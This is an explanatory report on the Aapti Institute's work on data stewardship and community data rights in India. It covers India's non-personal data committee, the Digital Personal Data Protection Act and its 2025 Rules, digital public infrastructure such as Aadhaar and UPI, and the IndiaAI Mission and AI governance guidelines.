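# The Aapti Institute in India's debates on AI and data protection

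## What the Aapti Institute is and what it means by data stewardship

The Aapti Institute is a research organisation in Bengaluru, India, that studies how digital technology affects people's lives and work, and uses its findings to advise policymakers and people who build technology. Much of its work concerns who should control data. The individual, the company that collects the data and the state are usually proposed. Aapti's researchers argue that groups such as drivers, patients or farmers should also have a say, and they look for institutions through which a group could exercise it. Four Indian debates bear on this idea: data protection law, above all the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023; digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange on which other services run; the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that funds computing power,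 datasets and skills; and the government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025.

### People, labs and money

The Aapti Institute was founded in 2019, according to *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021), a report it wrote with the Open Data Institute, a London non-profit. Sarayu Natarajan is the founder, and Astha Kapoor is the co-founder and director. Natarajan trained in law, public policy and political science, according to her OpenUK profile, *Sarayu Natarajan*, and has worked on digital infrastructure and citizenship. Kapoor comes from policy consulting. Her Brookings profile, *Astha Kapoor*, lists earlier work for the Planning Commission, which then drew up India's five-year plans, and for the Self-Employed Women's Association.

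Kapoor leads the Data Economy Lab, one of Aapti's two divisions. Its researchers collect working examples of shared control over data, interview the people who run them and publish design guides for people who want to start their own. By October 2020 the lab had studied more than 100 such schemes, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Practising data stewardship in India, early questions* (2020). The other division, the Digital Public Lab, works on government technology and human rights. For example, when the Indian government put most registration for COVID-19 vaccination online, the lab examined how this affected people in a country where many lack digital access. Vinay Narayan, then a senior research associate at Aapti, gave this example in an interview with Kemp in *Tributaries*, a series from the climate-data organisation Subak.

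Omidyar Network India, an investor and grant-maker, has the closest financial tie to this work. It set up the Data Economy Lab with Aapti, and the Internet Democracy Project's *Data Economy Lab* (2020), a notice for an early event, says the organisers expected the lab's research to be relevant to policy on non-personal data and consent intermediaries. Omidyar Network India's *Our Investments in ODEs* also lists a grant to Aapti for a study of what stops low-income people from using urban digital services. Other funders have supported individual projects. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an initiative of governments, companies and researchers, commissioned and funded the 2021 report on data trusts. The US aid agency USAID supported a nine-month study of data in Indian schools by Aapti and Mozilla, published in June 2024. The Mozilla Foundation's *Astha Kapoor* lists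 the study among her research.

### What a data steward does

Data stewardship means managing data on behalf of the people it concerns, under rules meant to serve their interests. A data steward is the person or body that does this, acting as an intermediary between a group and those who want to use its data. Narayan's definition, in the interview with Kemp, requires three things that are somewhat in tension: people and communities control who receives their data and for what purpose, they get some value in return, and the data still becomes available for public benefit.

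The case for data stewards begins with the weakness of individual consent. Most data protection law relies on "notice and consent", in which a company tells a person what it will collect and the person accepts or refuses. In an essay that the editors summarise in CCG's *Emerging Trends in Data Governance* (2023), Kapoor argues that this does too little for individual privacy and does not address harm to communities at all. For example, a dataset with every name removed can still show that people in one neighbourhood are poor credit risks, or that one group of workers will accept lower pay. The resulting decisions affect everyone in the group, including those who refused to share any data.

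The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute also describe two problems that keep useful data out of use, which they call "data hoarding" and "data fearing". Organisations hoard data when they overrate its value to them or the risk of sharing it. Data fearing occurs when people who expect to be harmed withdraw consent or avoid a service, so useful data is never created. A steward whom both sides trust is supposed to ease both problems. In *Data stewards in service of Artificial Intelligence*, Aapti researchers Sridharan and Girish extend the argument to AI. They trace some of the bias and unfairness in AI products to the way developers gather training data, and propose stewards as a way for the people behind the data to take part.

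### One group of drivers, three arrangements

Suppose several hundred ride-hailing drivers in one city want to use their trip records, which show where each journey began and ended, how long it took and what it paid. The city's transport department would like the records for planning bus routes. The drivers could deal with the department through a data cooperative, a data trust or a data exchange. It helps to distinguish these by who makes decisions about the data, who that decision-maker owes duties to, and how a driver who dislikes a decision can object or leave.

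In a data cooperative, which its members own, the drivers decide together. Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher (2025), in *Data Cooperatives*, treat democratic control by members as central to the model. A real case close to this example is Driver's Seat, founded in Colorado in 2019, which pooled records from drivers for Uber, Lyft and several delivery firms, showed members how to earn more, and sold aggregated data to public transport agencies. As the Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute described it in 2021, members elected a board, drivers held at least 51 per cent of the seats and votes, and at least 51 per cent of the profit went to members. The board approved every sale. A driver who objected could vote for other board members, withdraw consent, or ask by email for their records to be deleted.

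This gave each driver fairly little control, since the board held the rights over the data. MIDATA, a Swiss health-data cooperative in the same report, gives members more. An ethics board screens each research request, the general assembly then votes on it with one vote per member, and each member still chooses whether to contribute to the project. In both cooperatives authority comes from the members, but cooperatives can differ in how often members use it.

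In a data trust, trustees make the decision. The drivers would hand over their data, or more plausibly their legal rights over it, and the trustees would negotiate with the transport department on their behalf. The trustees would owe the drivers a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *What is data stewardship, and how could it address questions of power* (2021) compares this to a doctor's duty to a patient: trustees must act solely in the beneficiaries' interest, have no stake of their own in the data, and not be negligent, for instance by passing records to a department that cannot secure them. A driver who thinks the trustees have broken this duty can take them to court. The terms of the trust would also have to set out how a driver withdraws. A trust always involves fiduciary duties, while a cooperative's board can have them if its founders write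 them in.

Lawyers disagree about whether a legal trust can hold data. The legal consortium that advised the Open Data Institute's pilot projects thought trust law "inappropriate" for this, largely because data cannot be property under existing law. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, replied that people's rights over data could be the trust's property even if the data could not. His answer seems better, but the trust would then depend on what rights the local law grants and whether people can delegate them. GPAI's *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* leaves that question open.

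A data exchange, by contrast, is a technical platform for moving data between organisations on set conditions. The India Urban Data Exchange is a platform of the housing ministry's Smart Cities Mission, built with the Indian Institute of Science. It has three main components (IUDX 2021). A catalogue shows what datasets exist, a consent server checks whether a user may have one, and a resource server delivers it in a common format. The owner of the data sets the access rules and may set a price. In the example, the owner would most likely be the ride-hailing company, since it holds the records, and the "consent" that the server checks would be the company's. The exchange carries out the owner's rules and does not act for the drivers, so a driver with an objection would have to take it to the company or rely on data protection law.

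The drivers could also use the exchange themselves. If their cooperative held the records and listed them there, it would set the rules, and the answers for a cooperative would apply again. An exchange therefore determines how data is transferred but not who should control it. Aapti's writers do not always distinguish the two. *Principles for Revenue Models of Data Stewardship*, an Aapti paper by Ramesh and Kapoor, counts India's account aggregators as stewards, although these services pass on a single user's instructions about financial data and involve no group decision.

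None of the three arrangements deals well with passengers. Every trip record concerns a passenger as well as a driver, but passengers have no vote in a drivers' cooperative. The Ada Lovelace Institute article notes more generally that groups like these have no clear boundaries, that one person belongs to several of them, and that their interests may conflict. Giving rights to a community requires saying who belongs to it, which the article leaves as an open question.

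### How much of this exists

Data cooperatives and exchanges operate in practice, but data trusts that met GPAI's full definition were hard to find in 2021. That definition implies six functions: a trust lets people pool data, lets them set terms of use, negotiates with users on those terms, appoints expert trustees, binds the trustees with fiduciary duties, and guards against misuse. The Aapti Institute and the Open Data Institute approached about 100 practitioners and experts directly, circulated their survey more widely, and received 45 responses, 22 of them from people running stewardship projects. Seven projects reported performing all six functions, but one had given no name, two were not yet active, two built technology for other people's trusts, and one did not want the label. The seventh, Worker Info Exchange, which helps gig workers obtain data about themselves, agreed that it did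 not currently meet the definition. The sample is small, and 37 of the 45 respondents worked in Europe or North America, so it provides little direct evidence about India. But interest in data trusts was strongest in those regions, and the researchers found none even there.

In a follow-up project in India, again with GPAI funding and the Open Data Institute as partner, Aapti studied whether smallholder farmers could run a data trust for climate action. Narayan, a researcher at Aapti, told Kemp that it was infeasible, mainly because the farmers, who were poor and cared about the climate only so far as it affected their yields, had no reason to take part. One farmer said that anyone who asked farmers to log all their inputs on a digital platform would be politely told to leave. The result fits a caution in *Nudging Towards Data Equity* (Kapoor and Whitt, 2021) that researchers still need to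 evaluate stewards "in the wild".

Funding is another obstacle. Ramesh and Kapoor argue that technology companies, data buyers or state bodies will co-opt a steward that has no income of its own. They consider membership fees, as in a trade union, and fees that clients pay directly, as with some investment advisers. They would let a steward sell data only if the community actively takes part in decisions, because otherwise the steward becomes "yet another data holder".

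### From research to policy

Aapti reaches policymakers in several ways. It answers public consultations, which Narayan says it has done "quite a bit", and works with its funders to present research findings to officials. Kapoor writes for newspapers, including *Mint*, *The Hindu* and the *Deccan Herald*. Aapti also presents its ideas to organisations that commission studies from it, as with the GPAI report. Narayan told Kemp that being "overly critical" can be a problem with government, so Aapti acknowledges officials' difficulties and offers possible solutions and foreign examples. This is a sensible tactic, but it means that mild wording in a document meant for officials is poor evidence that Aapti agrees with the policy.

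During India's presidency of the G20 in 2023, Kapoor also served on a task force on digital public infrastructure (DPI) in Think20, the network of research institutes that advises the group. The Global Solutions Initiative's *Our Common Digital Future* (2023) lists her as one of 18 co-chairs under two chairs, who came from the technology group iSPIRT and the Observer Research Foundation. The task force's statement, T20's *Our Common Digital Future* (2022), suggests that "independent DPI steward institutions" might help govern such infrastructure. This idea cannot be safely credited to Kapoor or Aapti, because the statement pools the ideas of 21 members from 21 institutions, including the Indian groups IT for Change and Digital Futures Lab, and does not attribute ideas to individual members. Her signed work is better evidence of her views, particularly *Defining the Digital Public Infrastructure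 Approach* (Kapoor and Watson, 2023), a brief she wrote with another co-chair. She later sat on the task force under Brazil's presidency too, according to Tech Policy Press' *Astha Kapoor*.

Kapoor is also on the advisory boards of the India Urban Data Exchange (IUDX) and the Data Trusts Initiative at Cambridge, according to her Brookings profile. The IUDX seat matters more for Indian policy. In its 2021 overview, IUDX planned to bring the exchange to 100 cities within three years, and MeitY, the ministry responsible for electronics and information technology, saw it as a test bed for the rules on non-personal data that a government committee had proposed in 2020. The seat gives Kapoor a chance to advise people who build public systems, but it does not show that they took her advice. The design in the overview gives "full control" to the owner of the data, which differs from the community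 control that Aapti favours. A rule or design change that officials traced to an Aapti proposal, for example, would be proof of influence.

The same seat also bears on Aapti's independence, because in it Kapoor advises a government platform of the kind her institute studies. Omidyar Network India, which funds Aapti, has similar ties. It paid for a team supporting the national data platform of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and took part by invitation in a government working group on a digital system for agriculture. These ties give Aapti some reason to prefer repairing such systems to opposing them. Even so, Aapti's Narayan complained to Kemp that digital policies for farming were made from the top down, in documents that appeared only in English or at best Hindi, which many farmers in South India cannot read. Omidyar Network India's *Building a Pioneering Research and Policy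 Focused Hub* explains its investment in a research network that includes IT for Change, the Centre for Internet and Society and Digital Futures Lab, so a reader who discounts Aapti's views because of its funding would have to discount theirs too.

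## Community rights and India's data protection law

The rules on non-personal data that MeitY hoped to test on the urban data exchange came from an expert committee. The ministry set it up in 2019 under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. Non-personal data identifies no individual, either because it never concerned people, as with weather readings, or because identifying details have been removed. The committee's first report, in July 2020, proposed that companies and public bodies share much more of it. The committee also thought that a community could hold rights over data, a position close to Aapti's, but Kapoor had many criticisms of the report.

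### The committee's scheme

PRS India's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*, a summary by a legislative research group, sets out most of the roles. A data principal was the individual, company or community the data related to. A data custodian collected, stored and processed the data, and had to do so in the principal's best interest. A data trustee exercised the principal's rights on its behalf, as the health ministry would for citizens' health data. The committee also proposed data trusts, meaning rules and protocols for holding and sharing a particular set of data, possibly from several custodians, with a public authority managing them. Trusts in this loose sense need not involve a fiduciary duty.

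Any organisation could ask a custodian for data for sovereign purposes such as national security, for the public interest, or for economic purposes such as giving smaller firms a fairer chance. Custodians would provide public data, community data and raw private data for free. Firms could charge fair rates for data they had done significant work on, and would not have to share their algorithms. If a custodian refused a request, a new Non-Personal Data Authority would weigh the benefits of sharing and decide.

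Suppose a start-up asked an electricity utility for consumption figures by neighbourhood, which the committee would have classed as community data. The start-up, the utility and the Authority would all have a part in the outcome. The residents would have a trustee, but PRS India mentions only one power for trustees, to recommend transparency and reporting obligations to the regulator. On that account, residents could have rights over the data but no vote on who received it.

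### Kapoor's reply

Kapoor answered in The Hindu, in an article signed as Aapti's co-founder. She thought it premature to regulate non-personal data in a country that still had no law on personal data, but she shared the aim of opening up data that served only a few large companies. Her case for doing it differently rests on four premises:

1. Some data concern groups, so decisions about them are not for individuals alone. Her example is ecological information.
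2. A group needs a representative, independent of the technology companies, to deal with them on its behalf.
3. The representative must owe the group a duty of care and loyalty, as the trustee of a legal trust does.
4. A custodian that can sell the data it holds has a conflict of interest with the community.

The committee's scheme did badly on the last three. Kapoor could not tell how a community would deal with its custodian, what tied a trustee to the community, or who would sit on a data trust. She proposed treating data trusts as a type of custodian. The trust would then hold the data itself, its trustees would speak for the community, and the fiduciary duty would fall on the people who made the decisions.

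This does simplify matters, but it doesn't change the duties of the other custodians. A ride-hailing company would still hold its drivers' trip records and would still have to act in their "best interest", a phrase that Kapoor complained the committee never explained. It is hard to see how a company could do that while using the same records to set the drivers' pay.

### Who belongs, and who decides

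The first premise is sound as a claim about harm, because companies can use data against a group even when it contains no names. Mishra and Agarwal (2026) find in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* that existing law does not regulate this. The committee itself wanted to classify data as sensitive if it carried a risk of collective harm. But the fact that data can hurt a group does not by itself show that the group should control it. For instance, Parliament could ban lenders from pricing loans by neighbourhood, which would protect residents without anyone having to represent them. Kapoor must also show that groups have interests in data that general prohibitions cannot serve.

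On representation, Kapoor asked who the community is, since the committee gave examples, such as citizen groups in neighbourhoods, but said little about a community's rights and functions. According to PRS India, the committee's revised draft of December 2020 defined a community as any group of people bound by common interests and purposes and involved in social or economic interactions, whether in one place or entirely online. The drivers in one city fit this definition, as do their passengers and probably the customers of a single bank.

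Such a loose definition also damages the third premise. As Rathi and Upadhyay (2023), in *Is that even legal?*, point out, trustees cannot fulfil their duties if nobody has identified the beneficiaries specifically enough. (Their guide to Indian data law is a Mozilla publication. It does not present either author as Aapti staff, and it lists an Aapti tool as further reading, so its opinions are not evidence of Aapti's.)

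A community's rights over data can conflict with those of a member who disagrees with the group. According to the Centre for Internet and Society's summary of their article, Sinha and Basu welcome community data as a conceptual innovation but argue that individual rights must prevail in any such conflict. They base this on Indian privacy cases, including the 2017 Puttaswamy judgment, in which the Supreme Court held privacy to be a fundamental right. They read those cases as resting on "decisional autonomy", a person's freedom to make her own choices.

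Their rule is easy to apply to trip records, since a driver who objects can take hers out. It is much harder to apply to data about a place. A map of a street with one house missing still shows how crowded the street is, so no resident can really withdraw from it. If the rule gives every resident a veto, a neighbourhood of several thousand people would hardly ever agree to share anything. Otherwise, it protects a dissenter only from being identifiable, and the majority's decision binds her in every other respect. The second reading seems more workable, but it gives up much of the autonomy that Sinha and Basu set out to protect. Kapoor's article does not deal with the problem.

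Kapoor criticised the committee for not asking how communities carry their offline inequalities and power structures into their data rights. She mentioned indigenous data governance as a possible source of examples but did not propose a mechanism. A duty of loyalty will not solve the problem by itself, because landlords and tenants on the same street may want opposite things from a dataset about rents, and a trustee loyal to "the community" has no guidance on whom to favour. Indian law offers partial remedies. In a cooperative society, for example, each member has one vote, which prevents the richest members from simply buying the decision, although a religious minority could still lose every vote.

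Loyalty also requires a suitable legal form. Rathi and Upadhyay report that the doubt about whether a trust can hold rights over data also applies in India. Their closest Indian example is Open Transit Data Delhi, which pools public transport data. Its organisers, including the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and Omidyar Network India, used contracts instead of creating a trust. The guide suggests registering a non-profit company whose board owes a fiduciary duty to the community. Kapoor's repair could probably work in that form. The committee's choice of trustee looks worse, because a health ministry that uses patients' data to plan its spending can hardly be loyal to the patients alone.

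The fourth premise is too strong. Driver's Seat sold data on its members' behalf, and Aapti accepts some sales in its paper on revenue models. A conflict arises when the custodian keeps the money or decides alone.

### What became of the proposal

The December 2020 draft changed several roles. Custodians now had a duty to minimise harm to the community, a weaker duty than acting in its best interest but easier for a company to follow. Trustees could request "high-value datasets" for public purposes, such as research or better public services, and the Authority would rule on refused requests. Individuals would receive a notice and could opt out before a company anonymised their data. A community could form a society, trust or non-profit organisation and complain to the Authority about harm.

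The objections are weaker against that right to complain than against anything else in either draft, because a group can complain about harm without speaking for everybody in the neighbourhood or binding anyone who disagrees.

None of it became law. The committee had asked Parliament to remove non-personal data from the pending Personal Data Protection Bill so that the two sets of rules would not overlap. In December 2021, a joint parliamentary committee instead proposed one law for both kinds of data. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022, and its next draft, that November, covered only personal data. In January 2026, Mishra and Agarwal still described India's approach to non-personal data as a work in progress, spread across government policies with no binding legislation. They found that it treats such data mainly as a national economic resource and leaves the role of intermediaries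 unclear, as Kapoor had complained in 2020.

### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

Under the Act that Parliament passed in August 2023, only an individual can be a data principal. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) defines personal data as data about an individual who is identifiable "by or in relation to such data". Whoever decides why and how to process that data is a data fiduciary. A fiduciary's general obligations concern matters such as accuracy, security and breach notices, although the name suggests the loyalty that Kapoor wanted from trustees.

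A data fiduciary needs the individual's consent to process personal data unless the Act provides another ground. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only data necessary for the stated purpose. If a patient agrees to share her phone contacts with a telemedicine app, her consent does not cover them, because telemedicine does not require them. She can withdraw consent as easily as she gave it, though she bears the consequences of withdrawing.

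The state has much more freedom to use personal data without fresh consent. A public body may do so to provide a subsidy, licence or other prescribed benefit if the person has already consented for any such benefit, or if the data is in a government database that the central government has notified. In the Act's illustration, a pregnant woman enrols in a maternity programme, and the government may then use her data to check what other benefits she qualifies for. Public bodies may also process data to perform any function under Indian law, or for the security of the state. Section 17 lets the central government exempt whole agencies from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order. Individual consent is therefore weakest as a check on the government, which, as Mishra and Agarwal note, collects more data than anyone else in India.

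Most of this is not yet in force. The government is bringing in the Act and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) in three stages:

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions; the legal basis for the Data Protection Board |
| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers; the Board's power to investigate breaches of registration conditions |
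| 13 May 2027 | Notice and consent; state uses and exemptions; individuals' rights; data fiduciaries' duties; dealing with a company through a consent manager; penalties |

In December 2026, a company can apply to become a consent manager, but nobody can yet use one under the Act. Rijo (2026) notes in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that applications go to a Board with no named members. The ministry had invited candidates for chairperson and four members in May, but the appointments were still not final on 14 November, an official told the Hindustan Times.

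### Consent managers and data stewards

A consent manager is a registered company through which an individual gives, reviews and withdraws consent. It resembles a data steward in its duty to the individual. According to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, it must act in a fiduciary capacity for that person, and its directors and senior managers may not have conflicting interests in the companies that want the data. But its job is different from a data steward's, as the example of the ride-hailing drivers and the city transport department shows.

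With a consent manager, the department would send each driver a request through the platform. The consent manager would record each driver's yes or no, keep it for at least seven years, and let the records pass through in a form it could not read. A driver could later withdraw consent on the same platform. The drivers would never have to discuss the request or agree on common terms.

With a steward, the drivers would first settle those terms by a vote or through trustees. They might allow bus planning, forbid any transfer to the police and ask for better pick-up bays in return. The steward would then negotiate with the department and, if the talks failed, refuse on behalf of all the drivers. A single driver who refuses deprives the department of only one set of records out of several hundred, which gives her too little leverage to ask for pick-up bays.

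A drivers' cooperative could not easily act as a consent manager and also analyse its members' data. A consent manager must be a company incorporated in India with a net worth of at least 2 crore rupees (20 million, or about $240,000), which is 50,000 rupees each for 400 drivers. It is also banned from reading the data, so the cooperative could not study the records to show members how to earn more, as Driver's Seat did. Companies do not have to connect to a consent manager.

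The Act does not forbid stewardship. A cooperative that decided how to use trip records would most likely count as a data fiduciary itself and would need each driver's consent. Drivers could also agree privately to refuse a consent request, and then each decline it individually. This would be a kind of collective bargaining, but it would last only as long as every driver kept to the agreement.

### Data about a street

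In an interview with the Mozilla Foundation, Kapoor described geospatial data that shows a dense part of a city and a more open one. Construction companies could use it to choose where to invest, and rents or access to schools might come to differ between the two areas. The Act does not cover this data because nobody in it is identifiable.

The Act applies only to data about an identifiable individual. A map of building density identifies no individual and so has no data principal, which means there is nobody to notify, a builder needs nobody's consent, and a consent manager has no role. Residents who lost out could not complain to the Board, even after May 2027. The Act could apply in borderline cases. Mishra and Agarwal stress that the line between personal and non-personal data depends on who holds it and what else they hold, and a rent figure for a building with one household may well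 identify that household. But the Act offers no remedy for the street as a whole, whereas the committee's second draft would at least have let the residents form a society and complain.

Kapoor also described the opposite problem, in which communities are missing from the data. Some communities in Bengaluru do not appear on Google Maps, so their small businesses are hard to find, and a community that officials cannot see may go without lamp posts or pavements. This example supports her first premise, which lacked support in 2020. Prohibiting misuse would not put these places on the map, but a local body that organised residents to collect the data and then negotiated over it might. She wanted such intermediaries to owe the community a fiduciary duty, but conceded that they did not yet exist "in any meaningful, regulated way".

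There is no good evidence that Aapti considers the Act defective for this reason. Aapti appears to have published no comments on the 2022 bill, the 2023 Act or the 2025 Rules. Other organisations did publish comments. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Comments on the draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022* covers the bill, and Bedi, Kharbanda and colleagues (2025) responded to the draft Rules for the Centre for Internet and Society in *Comments and feedback to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. Aapti may have commented privately, as the ministry held consultations in seven cities, including Bengaluru, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). Kapoor's article doesn't show Aapti's view of the Act, since she wrote it about a different proposal three years before the Act.

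### Data in Indian schools

Aapti's study of school data with Mozilla gives a clearer idea of what the institute recommends for a large public system, in this case one with more than 1.49 million institutions and 265 million students (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). More than a dozen local experts worked across ten states in five groups of academics, education advocates and data scientists. Each group had a project on practical problems with school data, and the groups compared results at a four-day workshop in New Delhi in November 2023. This design is good for finding problems, but it cannot show how common each one is.

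The researchers identified eight problems. Different authorities ask schools for data at different times, and much of the work still involves paper and manual entry. Teachers do this work without extra pay. Many rural schools lack the equipment, which leaves gaps that can skew policy. Schools often cannot use the data they collect. The education ministry and the non-profit Pratham, which run the two largest education surveys, do not work together. States and the central government share power over education, which complicates any reform. The researchers also saw serious privacy and security risks in the number of parties with access to the data.

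They mainly recommended a central agency to collect education data once a year by a standard process and promote open data. They also wanted payments for teachers who enter data, a data specialist in every administrative block, yearly training, reliable internet connections, and financial incentives for states that follow central standards. They said non-profit and private funders should consider the long-term effect of their data. A "bottom-up feedback loop" would check whether anyone used the data schools collected, and leaderboards would score schools on how well they used it.

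Kapoor's emphasis at the launch was different. She said that students, teachers and parents "do not have the means to understand or challenge" how the government and private providers use their data. Yet none of the eight recommendations gives parents or students a representative, a vote or a way to object, and none deals directly with privacy. The feedback loop comes closest, but it is meant to find out whether the data is useful. A central agency would move control further from the school. The study was a joint one, so not every proposal can be attributed to Aapti, and an education ministry is more likely to hire data specialists than to share its authority with parents. Still, Aapti put its name to a plan for better administration that left out community control. A leaderboard would also produce data like that in Kapoor's street map. A school's low score names no pupil, so the Act would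 give parents no right to contest it, though it could affect every child there.

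## Public digital infrastructure, the IndiaAI Mission and the AI guidelines

School records are a small part of the data that Indian governments now keep on national platforms. Many of these platforms rely on a few shared systems, above all Aadhaar, a biometric identity number that nearly every Indian adult has, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. Such systems are called digital public infrastructure. A definition quoted by the Observer Research Foundation (ORF) covers both the technology and the "enabling rules" that govern it. Food rations are a good example of why the definition should include the rules.

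### What happens at a ration shop

Suppose a widow in a village goes to collect her household's monthly ration, which for most families is five kilograms of free grain per person. She gives the shopkeeper her ration card number and presses a finger on a scanner. The scanner sends the print and her Aadhaar number to the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar and sends back a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, the shop's device records the transaction and the shopkeeper weighs out the grain.

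| Step | What the software does | What rules and institutions decide | Where she can complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ration card | Finds her household on the state's list | Which households are on the list | District grievance officer, then the State Food Commission |
| Fingerprint | Compares her print with the one UIDAI holds | What else the shopkeeper must accept if the match fails | UIDAI about her Aadhaar record; the district officer about a refusal of grain |
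| Grain | Records the transaction | How much she gets and at what price | District grievance officer |

The National Food Security Act of 2013 covers at most 75 per cent of the rural population and 50 per cent of the urban population, and the government still calculates the numbers from the 2011 census. A family that became poor last year may therefore have no ration card, and a better fingerprint scanner would not help them. People who do have a card can still fail the fingerprint check, which often happens to manual labourers because their prints wear down. The software detects only that two prints do not match. The state's rules determine whether a cardholder can then use a one-time code or a paper register, or goes home without food. To complain effectively, the cardholder also has to work out which office caused the failure.

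### Aapti on governing these systems

Avani Airan, an Aapti researcher with a background in law, studies these "non-technical layers", according to the Open Data Institute's profile, *Avani Airan*. *The Governance of Digital Public Infrastructure*, a consultation paper she wrote with Hodigere and with Sridharan and Natarajan of Aapti, is the fullest statement of the work. It compares nine systems, including Aadhaar, UPI and Brazil's payment system Pix, and proposes four principles: inclusion, privacy and security, collaboration, and accountability with a route for complaints. It matches each principle to laws, policies, technical standards and operating rules, from a system's conception to its later revision.

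Several of their proposals would help the widow. They want the rules to require an offline alternative, officials to publish who holds authority over what, and complaints to pass through several levels, some outside the organisation at fault. Their treatment of independence is less convincing. They recommend that an independent agency run and monitor each system and resolve problems, and cite UIDAI and the National Payments Corporation of India, which operates UPI, as examples. But UIDAI would be judging complaints about its own system, and banks own the payments corporation. A State Food Commission comes closer to being independent.

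The paper also gives users a fairly modest role. They can answer consultations, send feedback and perhaps be represented on an expert committee, but they do not make decisions together, as members of a data cooperative would. Even these modest principles need enforcing, because, as Seth, Vitagliano and colleagues warn from Indian experience in *A Governance Framework for Digital Public Infrastructure*, systems may not follow their stated principles in practice.

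Kapoor has co-written several briefs on the subject for Think20. In the 2023 brief, Kapoor and Watson describe three pillars: open technology that works across systems, governance by laws and institutions, and a local ecosystem in which companies innovate while civil society holds the infrastructure to account. They ask for independent institutions to regulate this infrastructure, which would be a significant change for a system like Aadhaar. Their tone is otherwise favourable. They cite the 2.2 billion vaccine certificates from India's CoWIN platform as a sign of the value of such infrastructure, but do not mention the people whom online registration left out, a problem that Aapti's own Digital Public Lab had studied. The omission is probably diplomatic, since the brief was written for the G20 in the year India held the presidency.

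The next brief, *Catalysing Positive Digital Infrastructure Innovation* (Mishra, Nicole and colleagues, 2025), is more critical of India. Kapoor is one of its seven authors. It credits Aadhaar, UPI and the document store DigiLocker with widening access to finance and government services, but calls for stronger safeguards, citing private companies' involvement and reports of Aadhaar data for sale on the dark web. It proposes "data agency", meaning that citizens control how others use, share and profit from their personal data. Governments would mandate open-source, decentralised protocols such as Solid, which lets people keep their data in a personal store and grant others access to it. The government of Flanders uses Solid.

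A personal store would do little to help the widow, because the state needs its own list of who is entitled to grain. It would also leave the decision to each individual, which Kapoor considers inadequate in other work. The brief does mention data cooperatives, and an earlier brief that Kapoor co-wrote proposes them for small firms and small communities (Bühler, Calzada and colleagues 2023, in *Equitable Digital Transformation*). But the later brief mainly recommends individual control, and it has seven authors, so it is hard to tell how much of it is Kapoor's.

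Kapoor goes further in the Data2X interview *Reclaiming Power in the Digital Age*, arguing that open infrastructure can still exclude people or fall under the control of powerful actors. She proposes "micro-sovereignty", in which communities govern some digital infrastructure themselves, as community broadband networks do in Brazil. This is the closest she comes to applying data stewardship to public infrastructure. Her proposal suits services that can exist side by side, such as a village broadband network and a national one. Systems like Aadhaar would need a different approach, because a village cannot issue its own Aadhaar numbers. One option would be to give communities power over the exceptions made when a fingerprint scan fails.

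### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government has begun to treat AI as infrastructure too. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, about $1.25 billion, according to eGov's *India's AI Vision* (2026). About 44 per cent of the budget is for computing power. Private cloud firms supply time on graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The government subsidises this for start-ups, researchers and public bodies, which pay an average of about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour. The original target was 10,000 processors. More than 38,000 were available by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 the IT minister announced another 20,000.

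AIKosha, the mission's platform for datasets and models, opened in March 2025 and had more than 5,000 datasets by the end of that year. It receives less than 2 per cent of the budget, but it matters more for Aapti's ideas than the processors do, because a dataset of crop photographs or hospital visits describes people who may care what others build with it. Processors hold no such information, so the main concern with them is fair access. Most contributors of such data are ministries, companies and research bodies, and if a dataset identifies nobody, the DPDP Act gives the farmers or patients no say in how it is used.

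Aapti appears to have published no assessment of the mission. (Natarajan and Mitra gave input to an Indian Institute of Science brief on India's AI capabilities in July 2026, but this does not mean they endorse it.) However, the proposal by its researchers Sridharan and Girish to involve stewards in AI development would change how a platform like AIKosha works. They draw on procedural justice, the view that the fairness of a decision depends partly on how people reach it. Under their proposal, regulators would make room for public discussion of each use of AI in its own context.

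For AIKosha, this could mean that farmers agree on terms through a steward before anyone uploads their photographs. They might, for example, allow the photographs to be used in a free tool for diagnosing crop disease but forbid insurers from using them to raise premiums. The timing matters because it is very difficult to remove the influence of one group's data from a trained model. The main obstacle is that the smallholders in Aapti's study saw no reason to take part. A free diagnostic tool might give them one, but nobody seems to have tested this in India.

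### The AI governance guidelines

The mission funds AI, and separate guidelines cover how companies and regulators should handle its risks. MeitY set up a subcommittee on the subject in November 2023, and its draft report appeared on 6 January 2025. The Centre for Internet & Society, which submitted comments, said the draft took a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries and regulators coordinate their work on AI. Aapti does not appear to have published a response.

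The final text, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), came out that November. It has seven principles, or "sutras":

1. Trust is the foundation.
2. People first.
3. Innovation over restraint.
4. Fairness and equity.
5. Accountability.
6. Understandable by design.
7. Safety, resilience and sustainability.

The guidelines are not binding, as the lawyer Rahul Dahiya points out. MeitY believes existing law can deal with most of the risks and voluntary measures can cover much of the rest. For example, the DPDP Act would apply to a company that trained a model on personal data without permission, and consumer law would apply to one whose chatbot misled customers.

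Because the guidelines rely on existing law, they have the same gaps. Most of the DPDP Act is not yet in force. Even when it is, it will not protect a neighbourhood if a lender uses a model and anonymous data to charge its residents more, and the guidelines' principle of fairness would not bind anyone. This objection follows from Kapoor's argument about group harm, although she does not seem to have made it against the guidelines.

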